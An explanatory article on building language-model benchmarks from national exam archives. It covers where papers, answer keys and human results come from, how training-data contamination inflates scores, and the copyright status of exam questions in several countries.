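# Building AI benchmarks from national exam archives: sources, copyright and overlap with training data

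## What an exam benchmark is and how contamination distorts its score

An exam benchmark is a collection of past questions from an official exam that researchers give a language model to measure what it knows and how well it reasons. The exams include civil-service exams, university-entrance tests such as China's gaokao, and licensing exams for doctors, lawyers and accountants. Researchers have built benchmarks from the exams of Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Estonia, among other places.

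A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, the training corpus, adjusting the program's internal values (its parameters) to improve the predictions. Much of the corpus comes from the public web, and it can contain trillions of words and word fragments. Later rounds of training use smaller sets of worked examples and conversations. Unless the model has a search tool, it answers an exam question from its parameters alone.

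A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the responses. An exam benchmark takes its questions from an exam archive, a collection of past official papers, usually with answer keys, that an exam body, a ministry or a third party holds. An item is one separately scored question, with its options, figures and any passage it depends on. The answer key, official or unofficial, lists the correct answers that the builders use to score the model. On a four-option multiple-choice paper, the score is usually accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, and random guessing earns about 25%.

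Exam archives are often on the public web, where developers collect training text, so a model may have been trained on the questions, and perhaps the answers, before it is tested.

### Why builders choose official exams

Good test questions are expensive to write, and exam bodies have already paid for them. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, notes that subject experts write exam questions and design them to distinguish levels of human competence. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) notes that such exams set officially recognised standards. About 12 million people sit China's gaokao each year, so a mark on it already means something to the public.

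Official answers come with the questions, and they appear to be consistent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, found 31,312 groups of repeated questions in fifteen years of Taiwan's national exams and compared the official answers within each group. The keys agreed 99.91% of the time. Of the 27 groups that their check flagged, only two turned out to be real contradictions between self-contained questions. (Agreement is weaker than correctness, since a key can repeat the same mistake every year.)

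Human results are often available too. Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) obtained test-takers' accuracy for about 90% of the exams in *KMMLU*, a benchmark of Korean exams. The average was 62.6%, and most of the licensing exams require 80% to pass. They warn against comparing scores with these results too directly, because some exams attract more professionals than others.

The remaining attraction of national exams is their local content. Developers can test a model in Korean by translating an English benchmark, but Son and colleagues object that machine translation introduces unnatural language and mistakes, and that the translated questions still presuppose American law and culture. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, describes the same faults and warns that they can go unnoticed when developers do not know the language well. How much this matters depends on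 the subject. According to *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, earlier work on Korean professional exams found only a small gap between translated and local questions in medicine, and a much larger one in law. This is to be expected, since statutes vary between countries and anatomy does not. The effect also appears in Korean history, where GPT-4 scored 35% on the KMMLU questions, behind the 44% of HyperCLOVA X, a model specialised in Korean, even though GPT-4 had the highest overall score on the benchmark.

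### From MMLU to the national benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the first in this line of benchmarks, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, scored 43.9%, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on a long list of real exams, using official past papers and commercial practice tests. Zhong and colleagues released AGIEval the same year. They criticised MMLU's sources as unclear and used only questions from official exams, 8,062 in Chinese and English, though they took many of these from older datasets rather than the exam papers.

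Later benchmarks drew on individual countries' exams. KMMLU followed in 2024 with 35,030 Korean test questions, and *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) introduced a successor suite built around professional exams. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen et al., 2026) drew on 360 files from Taiwan's legal exams of 2020 to 2024, while *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used Exam-ET, a set of 1,614 questions from official Estonian school exams. Of the two newest benchmarks, OpenTWBench contains 255,854 questions from fifteen years of exam papers, while JFinBench has 321, all from 2026 exams, because its builders wanted questions that could not have been in any tested model's training data. The best model on JFinBench, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.8%.

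### Contamination and its degrees

Contamination occurs when benchmark items, whole or in part, appear in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92% on the same exam. One reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand, but nobody can tell from the marks which student did which.

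Exam questions can reach a model during its initial training on web text, during later training on worked examples, or after release, when a company may retrain the model on what users have typed in (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023, *NLP Evaluation in trouble*). A researcher who tests a commercial model on an exam may therefore be giving the company the questions to train on. Exam text can also come from outside the archive, through routes such as blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*).

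The mildest degree is question-only contamination, in which the training data contained the question without its answer. Poland's medical specialty exams are a likely case. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports that the publisher put each test and its key in separate files inside zip archives. The key file held only question numbers and letters, so even training data that included both files would not have the question next to the text of its correct answer. However, doctors may have discussed the questions and answers online, before or after the official release. *LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) cites earlier findings that exposure to the question alone can raise scores, possibly because the model picks up extra information from the surrounding text.

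When a question and its answer appear together in the training data, the model can memorize the pair. Sainz and colleagues consider an experiment completely invalid if the training data included the answers to the test questions.

Paraphrases and translations are harder to classify because they may share no long run of words with the original. Angulo and colleagues count an item as leaked, whatever its form, if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of GPT-4. Translation is a particular concern for exam benchmarks. AGIEval's civil-service questions, for example, exist in both the original Chinese and English translation, so a model trained on the Chinese paper has an advantage on the English version.

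It is legitimate to train a model on the subject an exam covers. A model that has trained on anatomy textbooks and then answers an anatomy question has done what the exam is meant to test. By Angulo and colleagues' definition, prior access counts against a score only when it lets the system reach the answer by some means other than the ability claimed.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this difference by reanalysing results from models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. They compared accuracy on the original wording of each item with accuracy on a paraphrase. Someone who knows the subject should do about equally well on both. Models trained on the leaked test items scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording, after a correction for paraphrases that were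 harder than the originals. Models trained on the legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage (−1.2 points), although there were only two of them.

Contamination is harder to define for real exams because exam bodies reuse their questions. Huang and colleagues extracted 629,343 questions from Taiwan's papers, and 265,736 of them (about 42%) were reprints from earlier years. A model trained on old papers therefore has a head start on new ones, as does any human candidate who practises with past papers. This head start seems fair if the claim is that the model could pass the exam, but it is contamination if the claim is that the model understands pharmacology.

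### How much contamination adds to a score

A simple model relates contamination to the score. Let *c* be the share of items that the training data contained, *a* the model's accuracy on the other items, and *m* its accuracy on the contaminated ones. Then:

observed score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *m*

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. If the model answers 95% of those questions and 60% of the unfamiliar ones correctly, its score is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.705, or 70.5%. This is 10.5 percentage points higher than its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

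The inflation is the observed score minus *a*, which equals *c* × (*m* − *a*), here 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this the estimated performance gain and compute it as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean part.

It is therefore hard to judge the inflation from *c* alone. If *c* stays at 0.30 but *m* is 0.62, the score is 0.606, an inflation of only 0.6 percentage points. If an evaluator knows only that the score is 0.705 and *c* is 0.30, and assumes that exposure never hurts, *a* could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.705. The lower limit, (0.705 − 0.30) / 0.70, applies if the model answered every contaminated item correctly, and the upper limit applies if it gained nothing from exposure.

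Contamination sometimes raises a benchmark score substantially and sometimes barely changes it. Singh and colleagues looked for overlap, meaning text that appears in both a benchmark and a training corpus. They flagged up to about half the items in COPA and SIQA, two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, but found no meaningful effect on any model's score. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, with virtually no effect. On MMLU, however, Singh and colleagues estimated a gain of at least 10 points for the largest model in Meta's first Llama series.

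Several things can keep *m* close to *a*. The matching text may be a stock phrase or the question without its answer, or the model may have been able to answer those items anyway. Model size also matters, since Singh and colleagues found that larger models generally benefit more from the same exposure. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same pattern, but no consistent gain on MMLU across the models it covers.

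The effect of contamination is easiest to measure when it is deliberate, because the experimenter knows *c*. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of a small model on clean exercises and another on clean exercises plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on the six, against 42.5% for the clean one, but the gain was very uneven. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. On the 2023 AMC, a related competition, it stayed at 77.5%, although the training data contained every item of both exams.

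The formula treats *a* as the accuracy the model would have had on the contaminated items without exposure, which holds only if the two groups of items are equally hard. Outside such experiments, they may well not be. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and are more likely to recur online. If the model in the example above would have scored 75% on the contaminated items without exposure, its score on the whole benchmark would have been 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.645, so contamination inflated the score by 6 points rather than 10.5.

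Removing contaminated questions can also raise a model's score. OpenAI flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, as contaminated. GPT-4 scored 161 on the full test and 167 without those questions. Probably either the flagged questions were harder, or exposure to them had little effect and the difference is noise.

If contamination raises every model's score by about the same amount, their ranking stays the same. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased items from four English-language benchmarks and found almost identical rankings, with no model moving more than three places. Contamination can reverse a ranking only if some models were more exposed to the test items than others. The model in the worked example, with *a* = 0.60, scores 0.705 and would beat an uncontaminated model with *a* = 0.65. Reversals may be more likely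 on national exams than on the benchmarks Xiao and Cheng examined, because developers probably differ more in how much Korean or Polish text they collect than in how much English.

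## Where the papers, answer keys and human results come from

Some exam bodies publish everything a benchmark needs. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination releases every national exam paper as an open-data PDF, with the official answer key. The archive covers civil-service exams, professional licences and technicians' certificates. Huang and colleagues went through 13,812 of its papers to build OpenTWBench. When exam bodies publish less, benchmark builders turn to question-sharing websites, paper archives or copies circulating online. The source affects how many questions are damaged or incomplete, how reliable the answers are, and whether human results are available to compare with the model's.

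### Official archives

The Korea Institute of Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE) runs Korea's university-entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), and posts the exam booklets on its website as PDFs. For *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected 664 questions from the mathematics booklets of 2014 to 2025. One year can have several mathematics papers. Before 2022 there were two tracks, Type A and Type B, and since then candidates have answered a common part and an elective. A benchmark builder therefore needs the year, paper and question number to match an answer or a statistic to the right question.

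Poland's Central Examination Board also publishes its exam papers every year. Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) took almost 19,000 closed questions from the board's school and vocational exams to build *LLMzSzŁ*. The board keeps questions and answers in separate files, and the format of the answer keys varied so much that the researchers had to match answers to questions by hand for everything except the vocational exams. They argue that using one authoritative source rules out duplicate questions. That may be true of Poland, but Taiwan's archive is also a single source and contains many reprinted questions.

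One archive can also supply several benchmarks. TMMLU+, an older Taiwanese benchmark, drew largely on the same ministry papers, and Huang and colleagues dropped 2,948 questions because TMMLU+ already contained them. Without such a check, good scores on two benchmarks may partly be the same result counted twice.

Official PDFs normally include the figures, but text-only benchmarks lose them. The Polish builders dropped every question that needed a picture or chart. A first search for missing figures removed 6,113 questions from OpenTWBench, and a later review removed 2,180 more, mostly for the same reason. The later removals were concentrated in dentistry (277), electronics (166) and diagnostic radiology (142), so a high radiology score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each question as an image of the original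 page. Listening sections are harder to include, because a builder who has the booklet but not the recording must either leave the section out or use a transcript, which tests reading instead of listening.

Older exam papers may never have been digitised. Cambridge Assessment's *Sample exam material* describes a British archive that goes back to the 1870s, most of it in hard copy. The organisation has scanned samples from 1950 onwards in the major school subjects. It may supply other papers for private research, subject to copyright law and a search and copy fee. Researchers have to know what to ask for, because there is no overall list of the holdings and one subject can have several syllabuses in the same year (GCSE Mathematics had five in 1997). Marking schemes were not common before 2000, so the builders of a benchmark of 1960s papers would need to write new answers or hire experts to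 do so. But the questions would probably be less exposed to web crawling than those in a public PDF archive.

### Question sites and unofficial copies

Crawling is the quickest way to build a very large benchmark. For KMMLU, Son and colleagues crawled 371,002 Korean exam questions and removed duplicates, parsing errors and doubtful items, which left 243,777. The questions came from websites where people upload exam material, and copying questions onto these sites introduces errors. For example, m² becomes "m2", or a question refers to a table that nobody uploaded.

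Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, checked KMMLU's test questions and flagged 7.66% as faulty. The most common faults were unclear or ungrammatical wording (3.67%), incorrect notation (2.42%) and missing information that the question depended on (1.46%). Another 42 questions contained their own answers. The flags are approximate, since GPT-4o assigned most of them. Models did better than usual on the questions that gave away the answer and worse on the other faulty ones. The check also found that 5.36% of the test set was duplicates and that 5.46% overlapped with the training questions released alongside it, so a developer who used those training questions would have trained on part of the test.

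For their own benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, Hong and colleagues used the government's PDFs instead. Software extracted the text, and 23 annotators corrected it in eight working days, at a cost of about $14,000. The work did not require subject experts, because the answers were official. *KMMMU* used both methods. It crawled the technical qualification questions and digitised the other exams from documents, and five Korean annotators then compared the results with the original material, including the answer keys. This check removes much of the disadvantage of crawling, if the originals are still available.

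Unofficial copies are most tempting just after an exam, when the official paper may not yet be public. On 24 June 2026, the day Guangdong's candidates received their gaokao results, the province's Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) published *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, a report on a test of eight models on that year's exam. The newspaper's education institute had assembled the questions by cross-checking several versions circulating online, and acknowledged that they might differ from the real paper. It had no complete copy of Guangdong's geography paper, so it used Shandong's, which it considered very similar in style and difficulty. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them.

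Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first place on the physics track with 708 points. The newspaper placed both among the top candidates whose results Guangdong does not publish. It argued that discrepancies in the questions did not matter because every model had answered the same ones. This is a reasonable defence of the models' ranking, although a badly copied question can still penalise the model that reads it most carefully. The argument is weak for the comparison with human candidates, because they sat the real paper. The history track is further from the real exam than the physics track because its total includes the substituted geography paper.

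Cross-checking online versions against each other can also miss errors, because several versions may come from the same photograph or one candidate's recollection and repeat the same mistake. Comparing them with the official paper, if one appears later, would show whether they are accurate.

### Official, provisional and third-party keys

An official answer key can change after the exam, because some exam bodies first issue a provisional key and invite objections. The final key may then correct an answer, accept a second one, or void a question. Taiwan's ministry had voided 5,430 (about 1.5%) of the 363,607 questions that Huang and colleagues kept after setting aside reprints, giving every candidate the marks. An outdated key would therefore cause far more errors in a benchmark built on these papers than the two real contradictions among the final keys.

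Voided questions also complicate comparisons with people. On an 80-question paper with one voided question, every candidate receives 1.25 percentage points whatever they answered. If the builders drop that question for the model but compare its score with the candidates' published average, the candidates have a small advantage.

Questions with several accepted answers are usually ambiguous, and Hong and colleagues discarded them. A benchmark builder could instead count any accepted answer as correct, which would keep more of the original exam but make scoring less uniform.

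Their further claim that the government's PDFs guarantee correct answers is too strong for official keys in general, which can contain mistakes. Jassem and colleagues found one in the key to Poland's 2018 exam on organising vehicle maintenance. For a question about which customers a loyalty programme is for, the key gave "insolvent" instead of "strategic". They found the mistake by looking for questions on which a model gave the official answer a very low probability. Searching thousands of questions this way takes little work, but it can miss errors if the model memorised the faulty key during training, because it might then give the wrong answer a high probability.

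When there is no official key, builders may have to use one that teachers at a cram school or publisher worked out themselves. Such keys are probably reliable on routine questions and least reliable on the hardest ones, which matter most for separating strong models. If a key is wrong on 3% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score only 97%. Comparing several schools' keys will expose some of the mistakes, but dropping every disputed question will also remove some of the hardest ones and make the benchmark easier.

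### Exams that never publish their questions

Some exam bodies keep their questions secret so that they can use them again, and others restrict copying. Builders cannot easily include these exams, so a national exam benchmark covers only part of a country's exams. Son and colleagues removed questions from exams with restrictive licences, which were mainly in medicine and finance. Of the 243,777 questions they kept, 235,976 came from licensing tests and only 428 from the CSAT. (Whether such restrictions are enforceable is a matter for the next section.)

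These gaps can change a score considerably, because models score much higher on some professions' exams than on others. On OpenTWBench, Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored 97–98% in clinical medicine subjects and 43–50% in a group of law subjects. A benchmark split equally between the two would give it about 72%. If the medical exams were secret, it would score about 47%, and if the law exams were secret, about 97%. Each figure would be correct for the questions used, but only the 72% would be a fair average of the two professions.

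The direction of the bias depends on the country. In Korea, several of the strongest models that Hong and colleagues tested met the pass criteria for most of the medical licences but almost none of the legal ones. Leaving out medicine, as KMMLU largely does, would therefore tend to understate how well models do on Korean professional exams as a whole. A builder can at least list the omitted exams and report scores by subject, so that readers do not assume the average covers all of a country's exams.

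### Human results for single questions

Results for single questions show where candidates went wrong, which an average mark does not. Park and colleagues give an error rate, the share of candidates who answered incorrectly, for 339 of their 664 CSAT questions. The rates come from EBSi, the online learning platform of Korea's public educational broadcaster, which collects answers from hundreds of thousands of candidates, a large share of the total, immediately after each exam. Park and colleagues call the rates official, but KICE does not release figures for single questions. Candidates who submit their answers to a learning platform may also differ from those who do not.

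EBSi publishes error rates only for questions worth three or four points. The 325 questions without a rate, about half the set, are generally easier. KCSAT-ML's "easy" group is therefore easy only relative to the other questions with published rates. It contains the 148 questions that up to half of the candidates got wrong.

The builders also turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones to prevent guessing, so candidates and models had slightly different tasks. Suppose 40% of candidates can solve a question with five options and the rest guess at random. One in five guesses is right, so 52% of candidates answer correctly and the error rate is 48%. Without the options, the error rate would be 60%. Park and colleagues therefore treat the error rates as a guide to which questions are harder, not as scores a model should match.

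Candidates' error rates are a useful but limited guide to how hard questions are for models. When models answered without extended reasoning, the error rate explained 27% of the variation in their average accuracy across questions, while the points assigned by examiners explained 15%. Son and colleagues found an even weaker connection on KMMLU, where models performed about equally well regardless of human accuracy, possibly because its exams attract such different candidates. A question that 60% of experienced engineers answer correctly may be much harder than one that 60% of school leavers answer correctly.

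Error rates can also separate models with similar scores. Park and colleagues count the questions on which a model's error rate is higher than the candidates', and see how far extended reasoning reduces their share. They do this separately for hard questions, which at least 76% of candidates got wrong, and for easy ones. Their measure is:

difficulty-aligned reasoning gain = reduction on hard questions − reduction on easy questions

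If extended reasoning cuts the share from 60% to 10% on hard questions and from 50% to 20% on easy ones, the gain is 50 − 30 = 20 points. The gain was 24.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, although their accuracy was comparable. The measure shows whether a model improved more on questions people find hard, but it cannot show that the model reasoned as a person would.

Japan publishes more detail. Its education ministry gives the National Assessment of Academic Ability every year to all pupils in Grades 6 and 9, and a national research institute releases the questions, answers and reports. For each question, the reports group pupils' answers into types and give the percentage of pupils in each. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 44 Grade 9 questions from 2022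 in science, mathematics and Japanese, with results from 928,509 pupils.

One mathematics question asked pupils to explain why the sum of two even numbers that differ by 4 is always a multiple of 4. The expected proof writes the numbers as 2*n* and 2*n* + 4, adds them to get 4(*n* + 1), and notes that *n* + 1 is an integer. The full explanation came from 20.0% of pupils, and 19.6% left the question blank. The examples of wrong answers include 2*n* + (2*n* + 4) = 2*n* + 6*n* = 8*n*, where the pupil treated the 4 as 4*n*. With this information, a researcher can check whether a model makes the same mistakes as pupils, as well as how often it is wrong. However, there are only nine questions in Japanese, four of them open-ended, so one answer can change a model's result substantially.

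Takami and colleagues took all this from published reports. Japan also lends assessment data to researchers under formal rules, which they describe but did not use. Individual pupils' records would allow a more precise analysis using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. It requires a record of how each candidate answered each question, which national percentages don't provide.

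### Comparing models with pupils and with licence candidates

School assessments can cover nearly everyone of a given age, as Japan's does, so a researcher can reasonably compare a model's accuracy with the average pupil's if both answered the same questions. University-entrance exams are a little more selective, but the CSAT still has roughly half a million candidates a year. Licensing exams have a much narrower group of candidates, who have chosen a profession and usually trained for it, so the pass mark is a more meaningful standard than the average.

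For Polish school exams, Jassem and colleagues report the candidates' average mark, and for vocational exams, the percentage who passed. Mistral Large, the best model overall, averaged 77.2% in high-school biology, against 35.7% for the candidates. The marks are not fully comparable, because the model answered only closed questions and the candidates also answered open ones. In the vocational exams, the model averaged 62.9%, above the pass mark of 50%, and 82.5% of candidates passed. These figures don't show that the model did worse than the candidates, because 62.9% is an average mark and 82.5% is a pass rate.

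Pass rates can also be erratic. The Polish pass rate in the arts exams fell from 100% in 2021 to 76.5% in 2022 and 0% in 2023, while the models' scores hardly changed. Jassem and colleagues left the arts out of their trend analysis because there was too little data.

A pass mark is more informative when benchmark builders apply the exam's full rules. Most of the 14 Korean licences in KMMLU-Pro require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, but met the criteria for only 10 licences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 77.7% and met them for 12, because its results were more even across subjects. Judicial scriveners need only 40% in each subject, with no minimum average. The bar exam passes a fixed proportion of candidates, so Hong and colleagues used its usual cut-off of about 54%.

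A model that meets the criteria still has not passed the licensing exam as a candidate would, because KMMLU-Pro leaves out questions that depend on images and covers only the multiple-choice stages. Many candidates must go on to a second or third stage with written answers.

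## Who owns an exam question

Copyright lets the author of a text or picture control its copying and publication for a limited period, and in most countries it covers exam questions. The leading English case is *University of London Press Ltd v University Tutorial Press Ltd*, from 1916. The defendant, a publisher of study aids, had reprinted papers from the University of London's entrance exam in a book for students. According to CIPIL, an intellectual property research centre at Cambridge University, the University of London had received a favourable legal opinion about such reprints ten years earlier. The matter went to court because of the university's contract with University of London Press, which hoped to make money from publishing the papers itself.

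The judge, Peterson, had to decide whether an exam paper was an "original literary work". He held that "literary" covered anything in writing or print, whatever its quality, and that "original" meant only that the author had not copied it. The defendant objected that the mathematics examiners, Professor Lodge and Mr Jackson, had drawn on knowledge common to all mathematicians and had spent little time on the questions. Peterson replied, in a passage Sinha quotes in *Case study*, that by this reasoning only historians who discovered new facts could own the copyright in their books. He also offered a rough test, that "what is worth copying is prima facie worth protecting". CIPIL calls this one of the most problematic maxims in British copyright law, presumably because it would protect almost anything that somebody had copied.

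The defendant also argued that its book, which included answers, served private study. Peterson rejected this too, because adding answers does not entitle a publisher to reprint someone else's book of questions. A published benchmark also combines someone else's questions with answers, though for a different purpose.

The Press still lost part of its claim because it did not own all the papers. Lodge and Jackson had regular jobs elsewhere and were not the university's employees, so the copyright in their questions began with them. They had joined the lawsuit as co-plaintiffs, and the claim over their papers succeeded. For other papers, the Press could not prove that it owned the copyright. Taiwan has a similar default today. According to TIPLO's *Copyright Act 2022 (2022-06-15 Amended)* (2022), a law firm's English edition, a commissioned author keeps the economic rights unless the contract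 assigns them, although the commissioning body may use the work. An exam body that hires outside question writers therefore owns their questions only if its contracts transfer the rights.

### The layers of rights in one paper

The first layer is the wording of the questions, which copyright protects. It does not protect the facts or ideas behind them, so anyone may write a new question about the same theorem. Very short questions may have no protection. EU law requires the author's own intellectual creation, and US law requires at least a little creativity. Both tests are stricter than Peterson's. A long clinical case history with five plausible diagnoses would almost certainly pass either one.

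Many exam papers also contain poems, articles, photographs and other works by outside authors. The exam body may have used these under a copyright exception for exams, in which case it has no licence to pass on. Even when it has a licence, the licence may cover only the exam. AQA, one of England's main exam boards, warns publishers that its permission to reprint a question does not cover any material in the question that someone else owns.

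The answers to an exam may have a different copyright status from its questions. A key that lists "1 C, 2 A, 3 D" is probably free to copy, because it leaves its author almost no room for creativity. A marking scheme that explains what earns each mark and gives sample answers is protected like other prose. In its policy on the use of its material, AQA (2024) claims copyright in its mark schemes and examiners' reports as well as its question papers.

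Finally, a collection can have its own copyright if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Under Article 7 of Taiwan's Copyright Act, that copyright does not affect the rights in the contents. Benchmark builders can therefore own their selection of 5,000 items without owning any of the questions, and an open licence on the dataset covers only what they own. The EU also protects substantial investment in collecting or checking data, even if the arrangement is not creative. Its Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating the data does not count. The EU right may therefore give more protection to a website that gathers old exam papers than to the body that wrote them.

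### Free, licensed and reserved papers

Taiwan does not grant copyright in its national exam questions. Article 9 of its Copyright Act excludes questions from exams "held pursuant to acts or regulations", along with statutes and official documents. 淡江時報's *智慧財產權Q & A* (2018), a quiz in a university newspaper, uses the civil-service exams as an example. OpenTWBench therefore needed no copyright permission for the ministry's own questions. The official answer keys are probably uncopyrighted too, since "official documents" include those that civil servants prepare as part of their duties.

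This exclusion depends on the exam's legal basis. In *2012 Xing Zhi Shang Su Zi No. 68* (2012), Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court treated questions from the AMC 8, an American mathematics competition, as protected literary works. The Mathematical Association of America owned the copyright in the English questions, and the Taiwanese publisher that had translated them under licence owned a separate copyright in the Chinese version. Anyone who reuses a translation of a protected exam may therefore need permission from two owners.

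Article 9 also leaves some doubt about whether a modern poem stays under copyright when it is printed in a national exam question. The safer reading is that the poet keeps the copyright, because the article does not mention works that existed before the exam. However, "test questions" could also be read to include everything printed in them.

United States copyright does not cover works that federal employees write as part of their duties, but this exclusion does not apply to most major exams, because states and private organisations run them.

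A government that holds copyright in its exam papers can license them for reuse. Japan's public bodies can adopt the Digital Agency's *Public Data License (Version 1.0)*, which dates from July 2024, for their websites. The license permits copying, translation, modification and commercial use. Users must cite the source, say if they have edited the material, and avoid presenting an edited version as the government's own. A benchmark builder who turns an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one would therefore have to say so. Numerical data and simple tables are exempt from these conditions because copyright does not protect them. This exemption should cover published pass rates and percentages of correct answers.

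Under the Japanese licence, users must obtain consent from the holders of any third-party rights unless the website explicitly says that the rights have been cleared. The licence also states that material covered by such rights might be unmarked, so a benchmark builder cannot assume that an unmarked photograph belongs to the ministry.

Taiwan's standard licence reaches a similar result through its definition of "open data". The *Taiwan Open Government Data License, version 1.0*, listed in SPDX's public catalogue of licences, limits the term to material that the agency owns outright or has authority to sublicense. A poem that the agency used without such authority falls outside the licence, even if the PDF is on an open-data website. Users who fail to credit the agency lose the licence retroactively. Questions that Article 9 already exempts do not need the licence's copyright permission, but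 its other conditions also apply to uncopyrighted information supplied with the data, so a benchmark builder should still credit the agency.

English exam boards reserve far more rights. AQA's *Terms and conditions* require written permission to copy, download or store its materials for purposes it has not approved. AQA's *Copyright and intellectual property policy* prohibits any use "in connection with the training of Artificial Intelligence powered tools or technologies". That clause does not mention testing a finished model, but the general restriction on copying still applies. AQA's conditions for publishers would also be awkward for a benchmark, because they exclude books that consist mainly of questions and forbid changing a question without permission.

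The boards do allow some copying for teaching. Pearson's *Copyright policy* lets approved exam centres copy past papers for teaching, revision and practice exams, provided they charge nothing. However, Cambridge OCR says it removes third-party material from published papers when the copyright owner has not allowed its use beyond the original exam. A published paper may therefore include a reading question without the passage it asks about.

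Whether these restrictions are enforceable depends on where they come from. Copyright binds everyone, subject to its exceptions, whereas website terms generally bind only those who have agreed to them. Some copyright exceptions override contracts. UK law, for instance, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, even if a contract forbids it.

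Secret exams have stronger protection in practice. In *Educational Testing Service v Katzman* (1986), a US appeals court upheld an order against the Princeton Review, a coaching company that had copied questions from the SAT and related tests. The owner could not safely reuse a question once candidates had seen it, so copying destroyed most of its value. A benchmark that published such questions would cause the same damage.

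### The Korean ruling on past papers

KICE, which runs Korea's university-entrance exam (the CSAT), lost a lawsuit over third-party material in exam papers it had posted online. The plaintiff was the Korea Literary and Artistic Copyright Association, which manages authors' rights and collects fees for them. From 2009 to 2019, KICE had posted questions from the CSAT and high-school entrance exams on its website, where anyone could download them. The questions reproduced all or part of about 150 poems, novels and artworks that the association managed. The association filed its claim in October 2019, originally for about 17.2 million won, according to the Asia Business Daily's report *Supreme Court*.

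The trial court ruled for KICE. It found that publishing the questions gave candidates equal access to study material and made the exams more transparent, and that nobody would use an exam question as a substitute for the original work. The Seoul High Court reversed the ruling in August 2021 and awarded the association 10 million won plus interest, or about 65,000 won per work. The Supreme Court of Korea dismissed KICE's appeal on 11 July 2024 (*2021다272001 손해배상(지)*).

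The dispute concerned only the downloads. Article 32 of Korea's Copyright Act lets examiners reproduce published works in non-profit exams without permission. The High Court explained that asking a poet for permission beforehand might reveal what was on the paper. That risk ends once the exam is over. The court accepted that KICE might still need to disclose questions while it handled objections and marking, but this did not justify unlimited downloads for years afterwards.

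A 2020 amendment added online transmission to the uses that Article 32 permits. The High Court said the amendment would not have helped KICE, because the use must still be necessary for the exam. The Supreme Court upheld the High Court's conclusion under the older version of the law, which applied to the case, and did not discuss the amendment.

KICE also relied on the right to quote published works for purposes such as education and research. A quotation must be subordinate to the work that contains it and follow fair practice. The Supreme Court accepted the High Court's finding that the downloads did not meet these conditions.

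It examined fair use in more detail. Korea's fair-use clause, in force since 2012, permits uses that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Courts weigh four main factors, much as American courts do:

- **Purpose and character.** KICE provided past questions for study, while the poems and novels were for readers to appreciate. This difference and the public benefit favoured KICE. But it had transmitted the works unchanged within the questions, so the court saw little transformation.
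- **Type of work.** The works were already published, but most were fictional or creative.
- **Amount.** KICE generally used poems and artworks whole and novels in part. For most of the period, it limited neither how long the files stayed online nor who could download them, so the court doubted that it had used only what it needed.
- **Effect on the market.** The association already licensed works for study materials, and a market for licensing them in online past papers was reasonably likely to develop. Free downloads threatened both.

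The court added that KICE had taken no measures to prevent further copying and had failed to name the source of some works (38 of 153, by the High Court's count). KICE could also have kept the papers online by paying the association's fees, which the culture minister approves. That largely resolves the trial court's concern about candidates' access to the papers.

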